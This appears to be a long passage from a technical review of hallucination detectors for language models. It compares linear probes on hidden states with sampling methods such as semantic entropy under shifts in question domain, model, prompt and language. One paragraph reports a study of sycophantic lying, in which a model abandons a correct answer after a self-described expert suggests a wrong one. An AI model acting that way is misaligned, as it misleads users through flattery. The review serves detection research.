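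Even in the later layers, the stable direction fails on some kinds of statements. At layer 25, a probe trained on statements about two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the hidden states contained a signal, but in a different direction. Both kinds of statement require knowing where cities are, but the five-city statements also require counting. Poulis and colleagues suggest that this kind of difficulty explains why the probes of Bao and colleagues transferred less well to benchmarks of real questions than to rewritten statements.

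### The truthfulness spectrum

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that hidden states contain some directions that indicate truth in every domain, some that work only in one, and some in between. A probe trained on a single domain would learn a mixture of these. It may fail in other domains because domain-specific directions dominate the mixture, even when a general one is present.

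Ying and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama 3.3 70B, using true or false statements of five types: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgments. Probes trained on any one type transferred well to the others but failed on what the paper calls sycophantic lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In sycophantic lying, the model answers a science question correctly, then switches to a wrong answer after a user who claims expertise suggests it. A single probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one.

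The two-dimensional example shows why joint training can help. If the training data includes both the trivia questions and questions where the cue is reversed, correct answers lie at (1, 1.5) and (1, −1.5), and wrong ones at (−1, −1.5) and (−1, 1.5). The cue no longer predicts whether an answer is correct, so the probe learns the general direction, (1, 0). The activations already contained this direction, but the probe couldn't identify it from the trivia data alone.

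However, a probe can also do well on all its training domains even if they share no signal. Suppose truth shows up only in the first of three activation values for trivia, only in the second for arithmetic and only in the third for medicine. Weights of (1, 1, 1) would work on all three domains. A probe trained on trivia and arithmetic would learn (1, 1, 0), work on both, and give every medical answer a score of 0. Joint training can succeed with or without a shared signal, but a test on a domain left out of training can distinguish the two cases.

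Azizian and colleagues found evidence of something like this. A single probe trained on all seven of their datasets worked about as well as one made by adding up the weights of seven separately trained probes. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be combinations of domain-specific ones. That can't be the whole explanation for their results, because probes trained on a single type of statement transferred to the other four. But it might explain why the joint probe also covered sycophantic lying, which no single-type probe did.

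The same paper explains why the ordinary cosine predicts transfer poorly. Hidden states vary a lot along a few directions and hardly at all along most others, and a probe's weights on the directions that hardly vary are mostly noise. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb)).

Suppose two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3), and on the test data their first input has a variance of 1 and their second a variance of 0.01. The ordinary cosine between the weights is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so the probes appear to disagree. Weighting each product by its input's variance gives (1 − 0.09)/(1 + 0.09) = 0.83. This equals the correlation between the probes' scores on the test data, so they would rank most answers in a similar order.

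This measure explained 98% of the variance in AUROC across pairs of domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is not very surprising, because it mostly means that a probe trained on one domain works on another if its scores agree with those of a probe trained on the second domain. The measure also cannot predict transfer without labels. To calculate it for the clinic, the company would have to train a probe on labelled answers from the clinic, and it could use those labels to test its old probe directly.

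These experiments also address a different problem from the company's. Most of the statements came from a dataset, and sycophantic lying starts from questions that the model can answer correctly. When a model has learned a misconception, its hidden states may look the same as they do for a true statement. Even a direction that perfectly tracked what the model treats as true would then miss the error.

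### The difference between the means

In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) studied a single direction, the average hidden state for wrong answers minus the average for right ones. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B with TruthfulQA and two dialogue datasets. Ranking answers by their position along this direction gave an average AUROC of 0.834. A linear probe on the full hidden state, with a strong penalty on large weights, reached 0.952. When they removed the mean difference from the hidden states and trained a new linear classifier, the AUROC fell to 0.499.

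That last result had to come out roughly as it did, so it doesn't show that a single direction held the whole signal. If right and wrong answers have the same average hidden state, any weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers gives both groups the same average score, and a linear classifier gains nothing from training.

Other directions can still help by removing noise. Suppose one number is the truth signal plus a topic effect, and another is the topic effect alone. If topics are equally common among right and wrong answers, only the first number differs on average, so the mean difference gives weights of (1, 0). Weights of (1, −1) do better because they cancel the topic effect. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard method that corrects for such correlations, raised the AUROC from 0.834 to 0.920, closing nearly three quarters of the gap to the full probe.

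Lee and colleagues report that the mean-difference directions from different datasets are orthogonal. Topic cues don't explain this, because the datasets pair right and wrong answers to the same prompts, so the topic of a question can't predict the label. Lee and colleagues think that different types of error have different geometry. The answers could still contain other cues, since people or language models wrote the false ones. Answer length is a weak cue here, with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.61 on its own.

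### Possible repairs

Training on more varied data is the best-supported remedy, and it can work with few labelled examples. Liu and colleagues trained on 41 datasets and got nearly the same accuracy on unseen tasks with 10 examples from each (about 400 in total) as with 800 from each (more than 30,000). Accuracy generally rose as they added more kinds of task. A company with a budget for a few hundred labels would probably do better to spread them over many kinds of question than to use them all on trivia.

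A simpler probe can also help accuracy on new data. Liu and colleagues compared logistic regression with a probe that uses only the difference between the means. On unseen tasks, the mean-difference probe was more accurate by 1.2 percentage points with Llama 2 7B, 1.3 with Llama 2 13B and 5.0 with Mistral 7B. It has less freedom to fit quirks of the training data, but it is also less accurate on familiar data, where it reached 72% with Llama 2 7B, compared with 79% for logistic regression. It also still needs varied training data. When trained on TruthfulQA alone, it was right 51% of the time on other datasets.

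Fine-tuning the whole model to judge answers was more accurate than either probe on unseen tasks, at 78%, but only after training on the varied data. Accuracy was 57% after training on TruthfulQA alone. Fine-tuning also requires much more computation than a probe, because the operator has to run a second version of the model.

The results of Poulis and colleagues suggest choosing the layer by how well a probe transfers. A developer who tested only on plain statements could pick layer 4 of Llama 3.1 8B, where the probe's AUROC on those statements is nearly perfect but it ranks negated statements in reverse order. Holding back one or two kinds of question from training, and choosing the layer where the probe does best on them, would expose the problem.

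Changing the prompt can also make a probe less accurate. Poulis and colleagues put a request to judge correctness before each statement and trained new probes on the resulting hidden states. Probes trained without the request on sums with two operations, such as (37 + 15) − 4 = 48, had transferred only weakly to statements about cities, but the new ones had an average AUROC of 0.96 on those statements. In some layers, however, probes trained without the request lost much of their accuracy on statements that included it. An operator who rewrites an assistant's instructions may therefore need to retrain the probe, even if users keep asking the same questions.

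Updating the model can have a similar effect. Ying and colleagues trained probes on four of their statement types and tested them on sycophantic lying. The AUROC was 0.74 with the base version of the 70B Llama model but 0.62 with the chat version. Each version had its own probe, so the drop didn't come from using an old probe on a new model. The result shows that further training can separate kinds of error that a single probe used to cover.

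Adding labeled examples from the new domain is the most direct fix, but how much it helps depends on the task. Liu and colleagues added training data in two steps, using Llama 2 7B and logistic regression. Adding other datasets from the same kind of task as the test set raised average accuracy from 69% to 71%, and adding examples from the test dataset itself raised it to 79%. Most of the second gain came from summaries of news articles, where accuracy on one dataset rose from 66% to 90%. On TriviaQA, the two steps together added only 3 points (the accuracies round to 71% and 75%). GPT-4 wrote false responses for the datasets that had none, so part of the large gain on summaries may come from the probe learning how GPT-4 writes them. For short factual questions like the clinic's, the smaller gain on TriviaQA is probably the better guide.

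## Direct comparisons under distribution shift

A probe trained on trivia may rely on cues that no longer predict errors on medical questions, where drug names and yes/no questions may also distort semantic entropy. To find out which problem harms error detection more, researchers train a probe on one set of questions, then test it and a sampling-based method on another set, using the same language model. The better method varies between comparisons, and much of the variation comes from the probe's training data, the length of the answers and who wrote them.

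### Two kinds of probe on unseen questions

Kossen and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in 2024, using TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ and Natural Questions. On question sets that the probes weren't trained on, semantic entropy probes had a higher average AUROC than accuracy probes for every model. The lead was 0.105 for Mistral 7B, 0.099 for Phi-3 Mini, 0.077 for Llama 2 7B and 0.062 for Llama 3 70B. For Llama 2 70B, it was 0.079 with short answers and 0.022 with long ones. The two kinds of probe had performed about equally on questions from the sets they were trained on, so the accuracy probes' AUROC fell more on the new sets.

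Kossen and colleagues describe the training data in two ways. In the main text, they say they trained each probe on one question set and tested it on the others, but in the captions of the charts that compare layers, they say they trained on every set except the test set. The appendix confirms the first description for the averages above, so those averages measure transfer from a single question set. This is the harder test, because more varied training data usually helps a probe on new tasks.

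They suggest two reasons for the gap. Semantic entropy is a property of the model, so it may be easier to predict from hidden states than correctness, which also depends on facts outside the model. An accuracy probe may also learn which topics the model answers well, and this helps little on other topics.

The sampling-based methods (semantic entropy, entropy without grouping and P(True)) all did better than both probes on unseen questions, but each needed ten extra generations per question.

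### One training set and five test sets

A wider comparison appeared two years later. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, trained detectors on one question set and tested them on five others, then repeated this with each of the six sets as the training data. The sets were:

- TriviaQA;
- CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge;
- Belebele, which has multiple-choice questions about short passages in many languages;
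- CoQA, which has questions from conversations about a passage;
- MATH, which has competition problems;
- SVAMP, which has simple arithmetic word problems.

Most sets supplied 2,000 training questions and 1,000 test questions. Each model generated its own answers, and GPT-4o graded them against the reference answers. The table gives the average AUROC over all six rounds.

| Detector | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
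|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.621 | 0.670 | 0.636 | 0.662 |
| EigenScore | 0.646 | 0.696 | 0.664 | 0.694 |
| SAPLMA (multilayer accuracy probe) | 0.569 | 0.576 | 0.571 | 0.579 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.527 | 0.528 | 0.521 | 0.527 |
| ICR Probe | 0.746 | 0.744 | 0.738 | 0.744 |

Both sampling-based methods beat both ordinary probes on every model, but their results are modest. At an AUROC of 0.67, a right answer gets a higher error score than a wrong one in about a third of pairs.

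The last row shows that hidden states can still be useful on new questions. ICR Probe is also a trained classifier, but its inputs describe how the hidden states change from layer to layer. It outperformed semantic entropy and EigenScore on all four models without extra samples. Only SpikeScore, the new method in the same paper, had a higher average, and it needs a simulated conversation of about 20 turns. The weak results therefore apply to probes that use the hidden states directly and are trained on a single question set.

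The choice of training set made a large difference. With Llama 3.1 8B, SAPLMA's average AUROC on the other five datasets was 0.636 after training on CoQA and 0.614 after TriviaQA, but only 0.522 after CommonsenseQA and 0.507 after Belebele, the two multiple-choice sets. These averages aren't strictly comparable, because each covers a different five datasets. A multiple-choice answer repeats an option from the prompt, so its hidden state may have little in common with that of an answer the model had to recall, which could explain the lower scores.

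Semantic entropy needs no training set, but its performance also varied by dataset. With Llama 3.1 8B, its AUROC was 0.71 on both TriviaQA and CoQA but 0.61 on MATH.

Deng and colleagues gave the models four retrieved passages with each question and tested probes trained only on CoQA. With Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy's AUROC fell from 0.713 without passages to 0.617 with them, close to SAPLMA's 0.597. On RAGTruth, semantic entropy scored 0.604 and SAPLMA 0.601. The drop on TriviaQA was smaller for the other three models, between 0.02 and 0.05, and EigenScore did not fall at all with Llama 3.1 8B. A model that copies a misleading passage may copy it in every sample, which would explain a drop in semantic entropy's AUROC. Results for semantic entropy without documents may therefore not carry over to assistants that answer from documents.

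### Why the two probes change places

Kossen and colleagues found that semantic entropy probes transferred better than accuracy probes, while Deng and colleagues found the reverse on all four of their models. The two teams gave the probes the same names but built and tested them differently.

One difference is that Kossen and colleagues trained their probe to classify questions as high or low entropy, while Deng and colleagues trained theirs to predict the entropy value itself. Entropy varies for reasons that have little to do with errors, such as how many details an answer contains. A probe that predicts exact values has to fit more of this variation than one trained on high/low labels, which discard the variation within each group.

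The test questions also differed. Kossen and colleagues used four sets of mostly factual questions, without the accompanying passages. The 2026 comparison moved between trivia, multiple choice, reading comprehension and mathematics, where semantic entropy itself was a weaker sign of error. A semantic entropy probe is trained to predict semantic entropy, so it is of little use when semantic entropy ranks only about two thirds of pairs correctly. An accuracy probe doesn't have this limitation because it is trained on correctness labels.

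The sampling temperature may have added to the problem. Kossen and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, while Deng and colleagues ran the Llama models at 0.2. If Deng and colleagues also used 0.2 for the semantic entropy samples, the probe would have had less disagreement to learn from.

The choice of model layers probably doesn't explain the reversal, since the 2026 probe and Kossen and colleagues' semantic entropy probes for Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B all used the last five. The accuracy probes differed more, since one was linear and the other had hidden layers, but in earlier comparisons this difference barely mattered on familiar data.

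Neither paper varies these choices one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most. For an operator, the low scores of both probes in the 2026 results matter more than which probe did better. A detector with an AUROC of 0.53 or 0.58 is of little use for deciding which answers to withhold.

### Long answers and broader training data

The strongest results for probes come from long answers. Obeso and colleagues compared their token-level probes with a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. They did not train the probes on MATH or on HealthBench, a set of medical prompts.

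| Test data | Model | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.719 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| LongFact | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.654 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| HealthBench | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
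| MATH | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| MATH | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The paper's abstract highlights the LongFact result for Llama 3.3 70B, where the adapter version of the probe scored 0.90 and semantic entropy scored 0.71. The training data included other LongFact prompts, so this result doesn't measure performance under shift. HealthBench does, and the gap is wider there. Semantic entropy fell to 0.604 with the larger model, while both probes did as well as they had on LongFact.

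These probes had much broader training data than the ones that failed in the six-set comparison. Obeso and colleagues trained them on about 25,000 answers from five models, including answers to long-form prompts about science (such as how viral DNA replicates), famous people, citations and court cases. HealthBench is a new source of prompts, but training on thousands of detailed answers about biology prepares a probe for it better than training on film directors and capitals.

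The labels may also give the probes an advantage on LongFact. The same procedure labelled the training and test answers there, and it counted a detail as an error if a web search found too little information about it. A true but obscure date could therefore be labelled as an error in both sets. A probe can learn this pattern and score well by recognizing obscurity. If the model gave the same date every time, semantic entropy would be low, and the evaluation would count that as a missed error.

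The results on MATH are closer. With Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy did slightly better than the linear probe (0.852 against 0.845), although the adapter version beat both. With the 70B model, the linear probe led by 0.07. Obeso and colleagues had trained the probes to find made-up names, dates and similar details, which is a very different task from MATH. The probes' performance here suggests that they learned something more general than how to recognize an invented name.

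Solution length could explain part of the success on MATH. Each solution's score was the highest score of any token in it, and the maximum tends to rise with the number of tokens. If wrong solutions are longer on average, even a poor token-level detector would do better than chance. But perplexity and token entropy were scored the same way and reached only 0.69 to 0.78, so length is probably not the whole explanation.

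Linear probes transfer better from long answers to short ones than the other way round. With Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained only on long answers scored within 0.05 of TriviaQA-trained probes on TriviaQA. On LongFact, probes trained only on TriviaQA stayed about 0.10 behind those trained on long answers, however many trivia examples they had. Training the company's probe on more trivia questions therefore wouldn't prepare it for a clinic assistant that writes whole paragraphs.

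A probe can also transfer well from a single training dataset if the new questions are similar. Tan and colleagues' probes performed about as well as semantic entropy on errors that varied between samples, even when they were trained on TriviaQA and tested on SciQ, or the reverse. Both datasets consist of short factual questions.

Absolute figures from different papers are hard to compare. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.910 in Obeso and colleagues' test and 0.713 in Deng and colleagues' six-set comparison. This difference of 0.20 is larger than most of those between detectors within either paper. Sampling settings can't be the only cause, because perplexity, which needs no extra samples, differed just as much (0.902 against 0.678). Obeso and colleagues scored only the tokens that name the answer, while Deng and colleagues averaged perplexity over the whole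 answer, so words with no factual content could dilute the signal. Differences in grading may also have contributed.

### Supplied answers and the model's own answers

Some evaluations give the model a true and a false answer to each question instead of letting it write one. This can make the comparison unfair to semantic entropy. Suppose the question is which protein the drug sotorasib targets, and the supplied answers are "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D". A probe gets a different hidden state for each answer, but semantic entropy gives both the same score because it uses samples drawn from the question alone. If every question appears once with each answer, true and false answers have identical score distributions, and semantic entropy's AUROC is 0.5 however well the samples reflect the model's uncertainty.

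Aiersilan found almost exactly this pattern with three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The linear probes' AUROC never fell below 0.90, while EigenScore and two simpler measures of agreement never exceeded 0.541. Aiersilan attributes the poor results for sampling to the evaluation protocol, not the methods. A method such as SelfCheckGPT, which checks the supplied answer against the samples, would avoid the forced tie. The probes' training and test examples came from the same sets, so the experiment doesn't measure transfer either.

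When the model writes its own answers, the graded answer comes from the same source as the samples, and disagreement can indicate that the model was guessing. The probe's task also becomes harder.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, measured how much a benchmark's supplied answers can inflate a probe's result. Their probe, DRIFT, uses the differences between hidden states at four upper layers. With Llama 3.3 70B, its AUROC was 0.96 on the answers supplied with HaluEval but fell to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the HaluEval questions.

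Wording explains much of the higher figure. Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a control that compares right and wrong answers using only their words. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on a medical set called MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. A near-perfect score on HaluEval may therefore reflect wording alone, and a user's question to the clinic's assistant contains no such clue.

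Not every probe benefits from these clues. SAPLMA had an AUROC of only 0.54 on HaluEval in the same study, while Aiersilan's linear probes exceeded 0.99. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe a prompt that contains both the right and the wrong answer, whereas Aiersilan showed the model one answer at a time. Results on the same benchmark can therefore come from different detection tasks.

The result in *PARALLAX* that looks best for probes comes from HaluBench, a collection of questions from several domains. With Llama 3.3 70B, SAPLMA's AUROC was 0.911 and SelfCheckGPT's was 0.535. Averaged over twelve models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, the figures were 0.879 and 0.557. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat HaluBench as free of the wording problem, but there are three reasons for caution:

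- The probes' training and test examples came from the same collection.
- The wording control had an AUROC of 0.77 on HaluBench in the main results, although the paper's overview chart puts it at about 0.50.
- The set has exactly 250 correct and 250 incorrect answers. This suggests that the answers came with the dataset, since twelve different models would hardly all produce an even split.

On RAGTruth, most detectors were close to chance with Llama 3.3 70B, including SAPLMA at 0.46 and SelfCheckGPT at 0.54. According to the text, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but the results also include scores of 0.39 and 0.78. The 0.78 belongs to a classifier trained on how much hidden states vary across ten sampled answers, so it uses both signals compared in this report.

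Hussain and Kantarcioglu also trained DRIFT on each of the six collections and tested it on the other five. The 30 AUROCs average 0.50, which is chance. The lowest is 0.307, from training on RAGTruth and testing on HaluBench, and the highest is 0.725, from training on HaluEval and testing on HaluBench. They attribute the 0.725 to the two collections being of the same type, but elsewhere they classify HaluEval as having supplied answers and HaluBench as having freely generated ones. A high AUROC on HaluBench after training on HaluBench is therefore a poor guide to how a probe will do on a new source of questions.

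### A new model instead of new questions

The company might also replace its language model while users keep asking the same kinds of questions. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *CHORD*. They trained detectors on models from two families and tested them on models from a third. They used eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and seven benchmarks covering factual questions, conversation, arithmetic, programming and the use of software tools.

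Ordinary probes did little better than chance. SAPLMA and the semantic entropy probe each had an average AUROC between 0.51 and 0.52 on every target model. Semantic entropy, which needs no training, averaged between 0.69 and 0.72.

In the six-set comparison, where the model stayed the same and the questions changed, SAPLMA still reached 0.57 to 0.58. The two papers use different benchmarks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that changing the model removes even the small amount of signal that remains when only the questions change.

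The failure is unsurprising, because positions in a hidden state have no fixed meaning across models. The hundredth number in a Llama model's hidden state has no particular relation to the hundredth in a Qwen model's, and the two hidden states can differ in length. In the *CHORD* experiments, Deng and colleagues made the lengths equal by spreading out the shorter hidden states and filling the gaps with zeros, but this doesn't give the positions a common meaning.

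CHORD, the proposed method, relies more on relations between hidden states. If one model's hidden states were a rotated copy of another's, the individual values would change, but the distance between any two hidden states would stay the same. CHORD divides the hidden states from several layers and tokens into blocks, then feeds a trained network the similarity between blocks and their distance from each other in the text and in the model. During training, it repeatedly holds out one of the source models and favors updates that also help on that model.

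CHORD's average AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.83 on the six Llama and Qwen models. With Llama 3.1 8B as the target, its AUROC was 0.806, compared with 0.733 when the held-out models were not used in training and 0.716 for the best untrained method. A detector based on hidden states can therefore beat sampling on an unfamiliar model, but it needs labelled answers from several other models and a more complex design than a linear probe.

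These results seem to conflict with Obeso and colleagues' finding that a probe worked almost as well on text from other models. But Obeso and colleagues passed that text through the model on which they had trained the probe, so the probe still received the kind of hidden state it had learned from. In the *CHORD* test, both the text and the hidden states came from the new model.

An operator who changes the language model therefore has two simple options. They can keep the old probe and run the old model on the new model's answers to produce hidden states, or they can train a new probe on the new model's answers to the original training questions. The original reference answers can be used to grade the new answers, but the old labels can't be reused because the new model will make different mistakes.

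### Languages, prompting styles and reasoning models

There is much less evidence about changes of language. *PARALLAX* covers only English. In the six-set comparison, the Belebele questions were spread roughly evenly across all of the benchmark's Latin-alphabet languages, so languages with little training text had about as many questions as English. With Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on this mixture performed at chance on the other five sets (0.507 for SAPLMA and 0.500 for the semantic entropy probe). Probes trained on CommonsenseQA, the other multiple-choice set, did similarly (0.522 and 0.510), so the cause may be the answer format rather than the mixture of languages.

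The mixture of languages seems to have reduced the performance of semantic entropy only slightly. With Llama 3.1 8B, its AUROC was 0.636 on Belebele and 0.658 on CommonsenseQA. But multiple-choice questions don't test what may be its main weakness in other languages. The grouping model only has to compare a few fixed options, and grouping free-form answers would be much harder in a language that was rare in its training data.

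A more direct test would be to train a probe on the English version of Belebele and test it on the same questions in other languages, so that only the language changes. Until someone reports such a test for both kinds of detector, an operator serving speakers of a low-resource language would need labelled answers in that language to choose well between them.

The evidence on step-by-step reasoning is somewhat better. In the six-set comparison, Deng and colleagues ran both Qwen3 models in the mode that encourages longer reasoning before answering. The detectors ranked in the same order as with the Llama models, which ran without such a mode. EigenScore scored 0.09 higher than SAPLMA with Qwen3 8B and 0.12 higher with Qwen3 14B.

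Semantic entropy did worst on mathematics, with AUROCs of 0.574 and 0.581 on MATH for the two Qwen3 models. For Llama 3.1 8B it was 0.614, far below the 0.852 that Obeso and colleagues report for the same model and the same source of problems. One possible reason is that two solutions can reach the same number by different steps, so a grouping model that compares the full solutions may put them in separate groups. A model that compares only the final numbers should group them together. An operator using semantic entropy with a reasoning model should therefore check what text the grouping model receives.

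*PARALLAX* includes two models trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On HaluBench, SAPLMA had an AUROC of 0.792 with the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.865 with the 70-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.911 for the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B. SelfCheckGPT reached 0.524 and 0.635. Probes still worked on these models, though somewhat less well. But if the answers did come with the dataset, the models were scoring finished answers, whereas an operator would be dealing with answers the models had reasoned towards themselves.

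None of these experiments trains a probe on direct answers and tests it on reasoned answers to the same questions. Obeso and colleagues' test on MATH comes closest, but it changes the subject as well as the style. Some loss of accuracy seems likely, since Poulis and colleagues found that adding an instruction to the prompt could make existing probes much less accurate. Reasoning can also cause problems for sampling by making correct samples disagree more often, as Nakkiran and colleagues found with base models on arithmetic.

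### Cost and access

Sampling usually takes 5 to 10 extra generations per question, and methods that group answers by meaning must also compare them. A system can generate the samples in parallel to shorten the wait, but the operator still pays for all the computation. That expense grows with the length of the answers.

A probe adds much less time than sampling more responses. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that extracting the hidden states took about 10 milliseconds per prompt, and SAPLMA took another 111 milliseconds. The added time isn't always negligible, though. DRIFT took 1.2 seconds, partly because it gives its classifier about 49,000 numbers per answer. SelfCheckGPT, which relies on sampling, needed ten more generations from the language model.

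Unlike sampling, a probe requires training data. An accuracy probe needs graded answers, while a semantic entropy probe needs no grading, but sampling answers to 2,000 training questions takes as much compute as running semantic entropy directly on 2,000 live ones. An assistant with steady traffic would soon save that much compute by using the probe. The operator has to collect new data and retrain the probe whenever a new model or a new kind of question makes it unreliable.

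An operator's access to the model may determine which method to use, before compute is a consideration. If the operator can reach the model only through a provider's interface, the counting version of semantic entropy still works, but an ordinary probe usually doesn't, because it needs hidden states. EigenScore needs both hidden states and multiple sampled responses.

Running a closed model's answers through an open-weight model with its own probe would avoid the need for access to the closed model's activations. This takes one pass over the finished text, which requires much less compute than generating ten new answers. Obeso and colleagues tested probes across five open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and found that they lost little accuracy on another model's text. The probes did worse when the text came from a larger model, perhaps because a small model lacks the knowledge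 to recognize some correct details. A company that uses a small open-weight model to check a much larger closed one should therefore expect more false alarms on the obscure facts that the larger model gets right.

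## Combining sampling and probes

An operator who runs an open-weight model can combine sampling with a probe, which helps if the two methods miss different errors. When the model repeats the same wrong answer across samples, semantic entropy is as low as it is for a confident right answer, but a probe may still distinguish the two. On an unfamiliar topic, a probe may give a wrong answer a low error score even though the sampled answers clearly differ in meaning.

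The gain depends on how closely the two scores are correlated. Suppose two detectors each have an AUROC of 0.80, their scores are normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong answers, and the correlation between them within each group is ρ. The AUROC of their average is then

Φ(0.84 × √(2/(1 + ρ))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ(0.84) = 0.80. If ρ is 1, the second detector adds nothing. If ρ is 0.5, the AUROC rises to 0.83, and if ρ is 0, it rises to 0.88.

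Distribution shift can turn this gain into a loss. If the probe falls to chance on the clinic's questions while semantic entropy stays at 0.80, the average of the two has an AUROC of only 0.69 when ρ is 0.5. The company would then do better with semantic entropy alone, but it couldn't learn this from its trivia data.

### Semantic entropy and an accuracy probe

Phillips and colleagues combined semantic entropy with an accuracy probe for four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they used 1,000 questions from each of TriviaQA, BioASQ and MedicalQA, with 70% for training, 15% for calibration and 15% for testing. The probe estimated the probability of error from the hidden state at the question's last token. A logistic regression then combined this estimate with the semantic entropy of ten sampled responses to produce a single score.

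On TriviaQA, the rank correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.34 (Gemma 3 4B) to 0.54 (Qwen3 4B). These figures cover right and wrong answers together. The scores correlate partly because both track errors, so the correlation is probably lower among right answers alone or wrong answers alone.

The potential benefit of adding a probe is clearest with Qwen3 4B. Many of its TriviaQA answers had a semantic entropy of zero, including a number of wrong ones. The probe's scores for these answers varied and were often higher for the wrong ones. For example, if half of the wrong answers and 90% of the right ones have zero entropy, then 45% of the pairs of one wrong and one right answer are tied. Each tie counts as half a correct ranking in the AUROC. If the probe ranks three quarters of the tied pairs correctly, using it to break the ties raises the AUROC by 0.45 × 0.25, or about 0.11.

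The table gives the AUROC of each score and of the combination.

| Question set | Model | Semantic entropy | Accuracy probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| TriviaQA | Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| TriviaQA | Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |
| BioASQ | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.737 | 0.669 | 0.702 |
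| BioASQ | Qwen3 4B | 0.717 | 0.709 | 0.722 |
| BioASQ | Gemma 3 4B | 0.777 | 0.746 | 0.761 |
| BioASQ | Ministral 8B | 0.811 | 0.759 | 0.791 |
| MedicalQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.688 | 0.642 | 0.666 |
| MedicalQA | Qwen3 4B | 0.648 | 0.671 | 0.681 |
| MedicalQA | Gemma 3 4B | 0.701 | 0.755 | 0.789 |
| MedicalQA | Ministral 8B | 0.772 | 0.569 | 0.628 |

The combination beat the probe in all twelve cases, but it beat semantic entropy in only five. Averaged over the models, it was ahead of semantic entropy on TriviaQA (0.839 against 0.826) and behind on the other two sets. These results are weaker than the consistent AUROC improvements the paper describes on all three sets. That description better fits the results for scores that take less compute. Adding the probe to the answer's average log-probability raised the AUROC in ten of twelve cases, and adding it to a semantic entropy probe did so in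 nine. With 150 test questions per set, many of the individual differences are small enough to be noise.

The regression can do worse than one of its two inputs alone, probably because Phillips and colleagues trained the probe and the regression on the same 700 answers. Overfitting makes the probe look more accurate on those answers than it is on new ones, so the regression gives it too much weight. They call this bias mild because they penalized large weights. But with Ministral 8B on MedicalQA, the combined AUROC was much closer to the probe's than to semantic entropy's, as expected if the probe had too much weight. An operator can avoid the problem by splitting the data into fifths, scoring each fifth with a probe trained on the other four, and fitting the regression to those scores.

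Phillips and colleagues also measured how closely the error rate among accepted test answers matched the rate the threshold was tuned for. They set targets from 5% to 30% and averaged the gaps between target and actual rates. With Ministral 8B on BioASQ, semantic entropy missed the strict targets by a wide margin, and the combined score came closer. But the combined score had a smaller average gap than semantic entropy in only five of the twelve cases.

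Phillips and colleagues acknowledge an exception on MedicalQA, where neither the probe nor the combination reliably improved on semantic entropy's average gap. They attribute this to the difficulty of calibrating a probe when the model is rarely right. There are also very few right answers for a threshold to accept on this dataset.

The training, calibration and test questions always came from the same set, so none of these results measures performance under distribution shift. The combinations in the table also need ten samples per question, so the paper's claim that the gains need only a single pass through the model can't apply to them.

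### Ensembles of many scores

A combination can include more than two scores. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) trained classifiers on sets of uncertainty scores ("UQ" stands for uncertainty quantification). They used four closed models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) and nine datasets covering mathematics, factual questions, reading comprehension, code and long answers.

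The scores came from agreement among ten sampled answers, from token probabilities, and from asking a model whether the answer was right. For long answers, the classifier scored each claim separately. It did not use hidden states because the providers of these models don't expose them. The study therefore supports combining sampling with other output-based scores, but it did not test whether adding a probe would help.

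The best ensemble had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of 32 combinations of model and dataset. Chauhan and colleagues chose the best single score by its test results, and apparently chose the best of four ways of combining the scores by test results too, so the single scores and the ensembles had a similar advantage. On the five short-answer datasets, the ensembles' average AUROC was about 0.82, compared with 0.79 for the best single scores.

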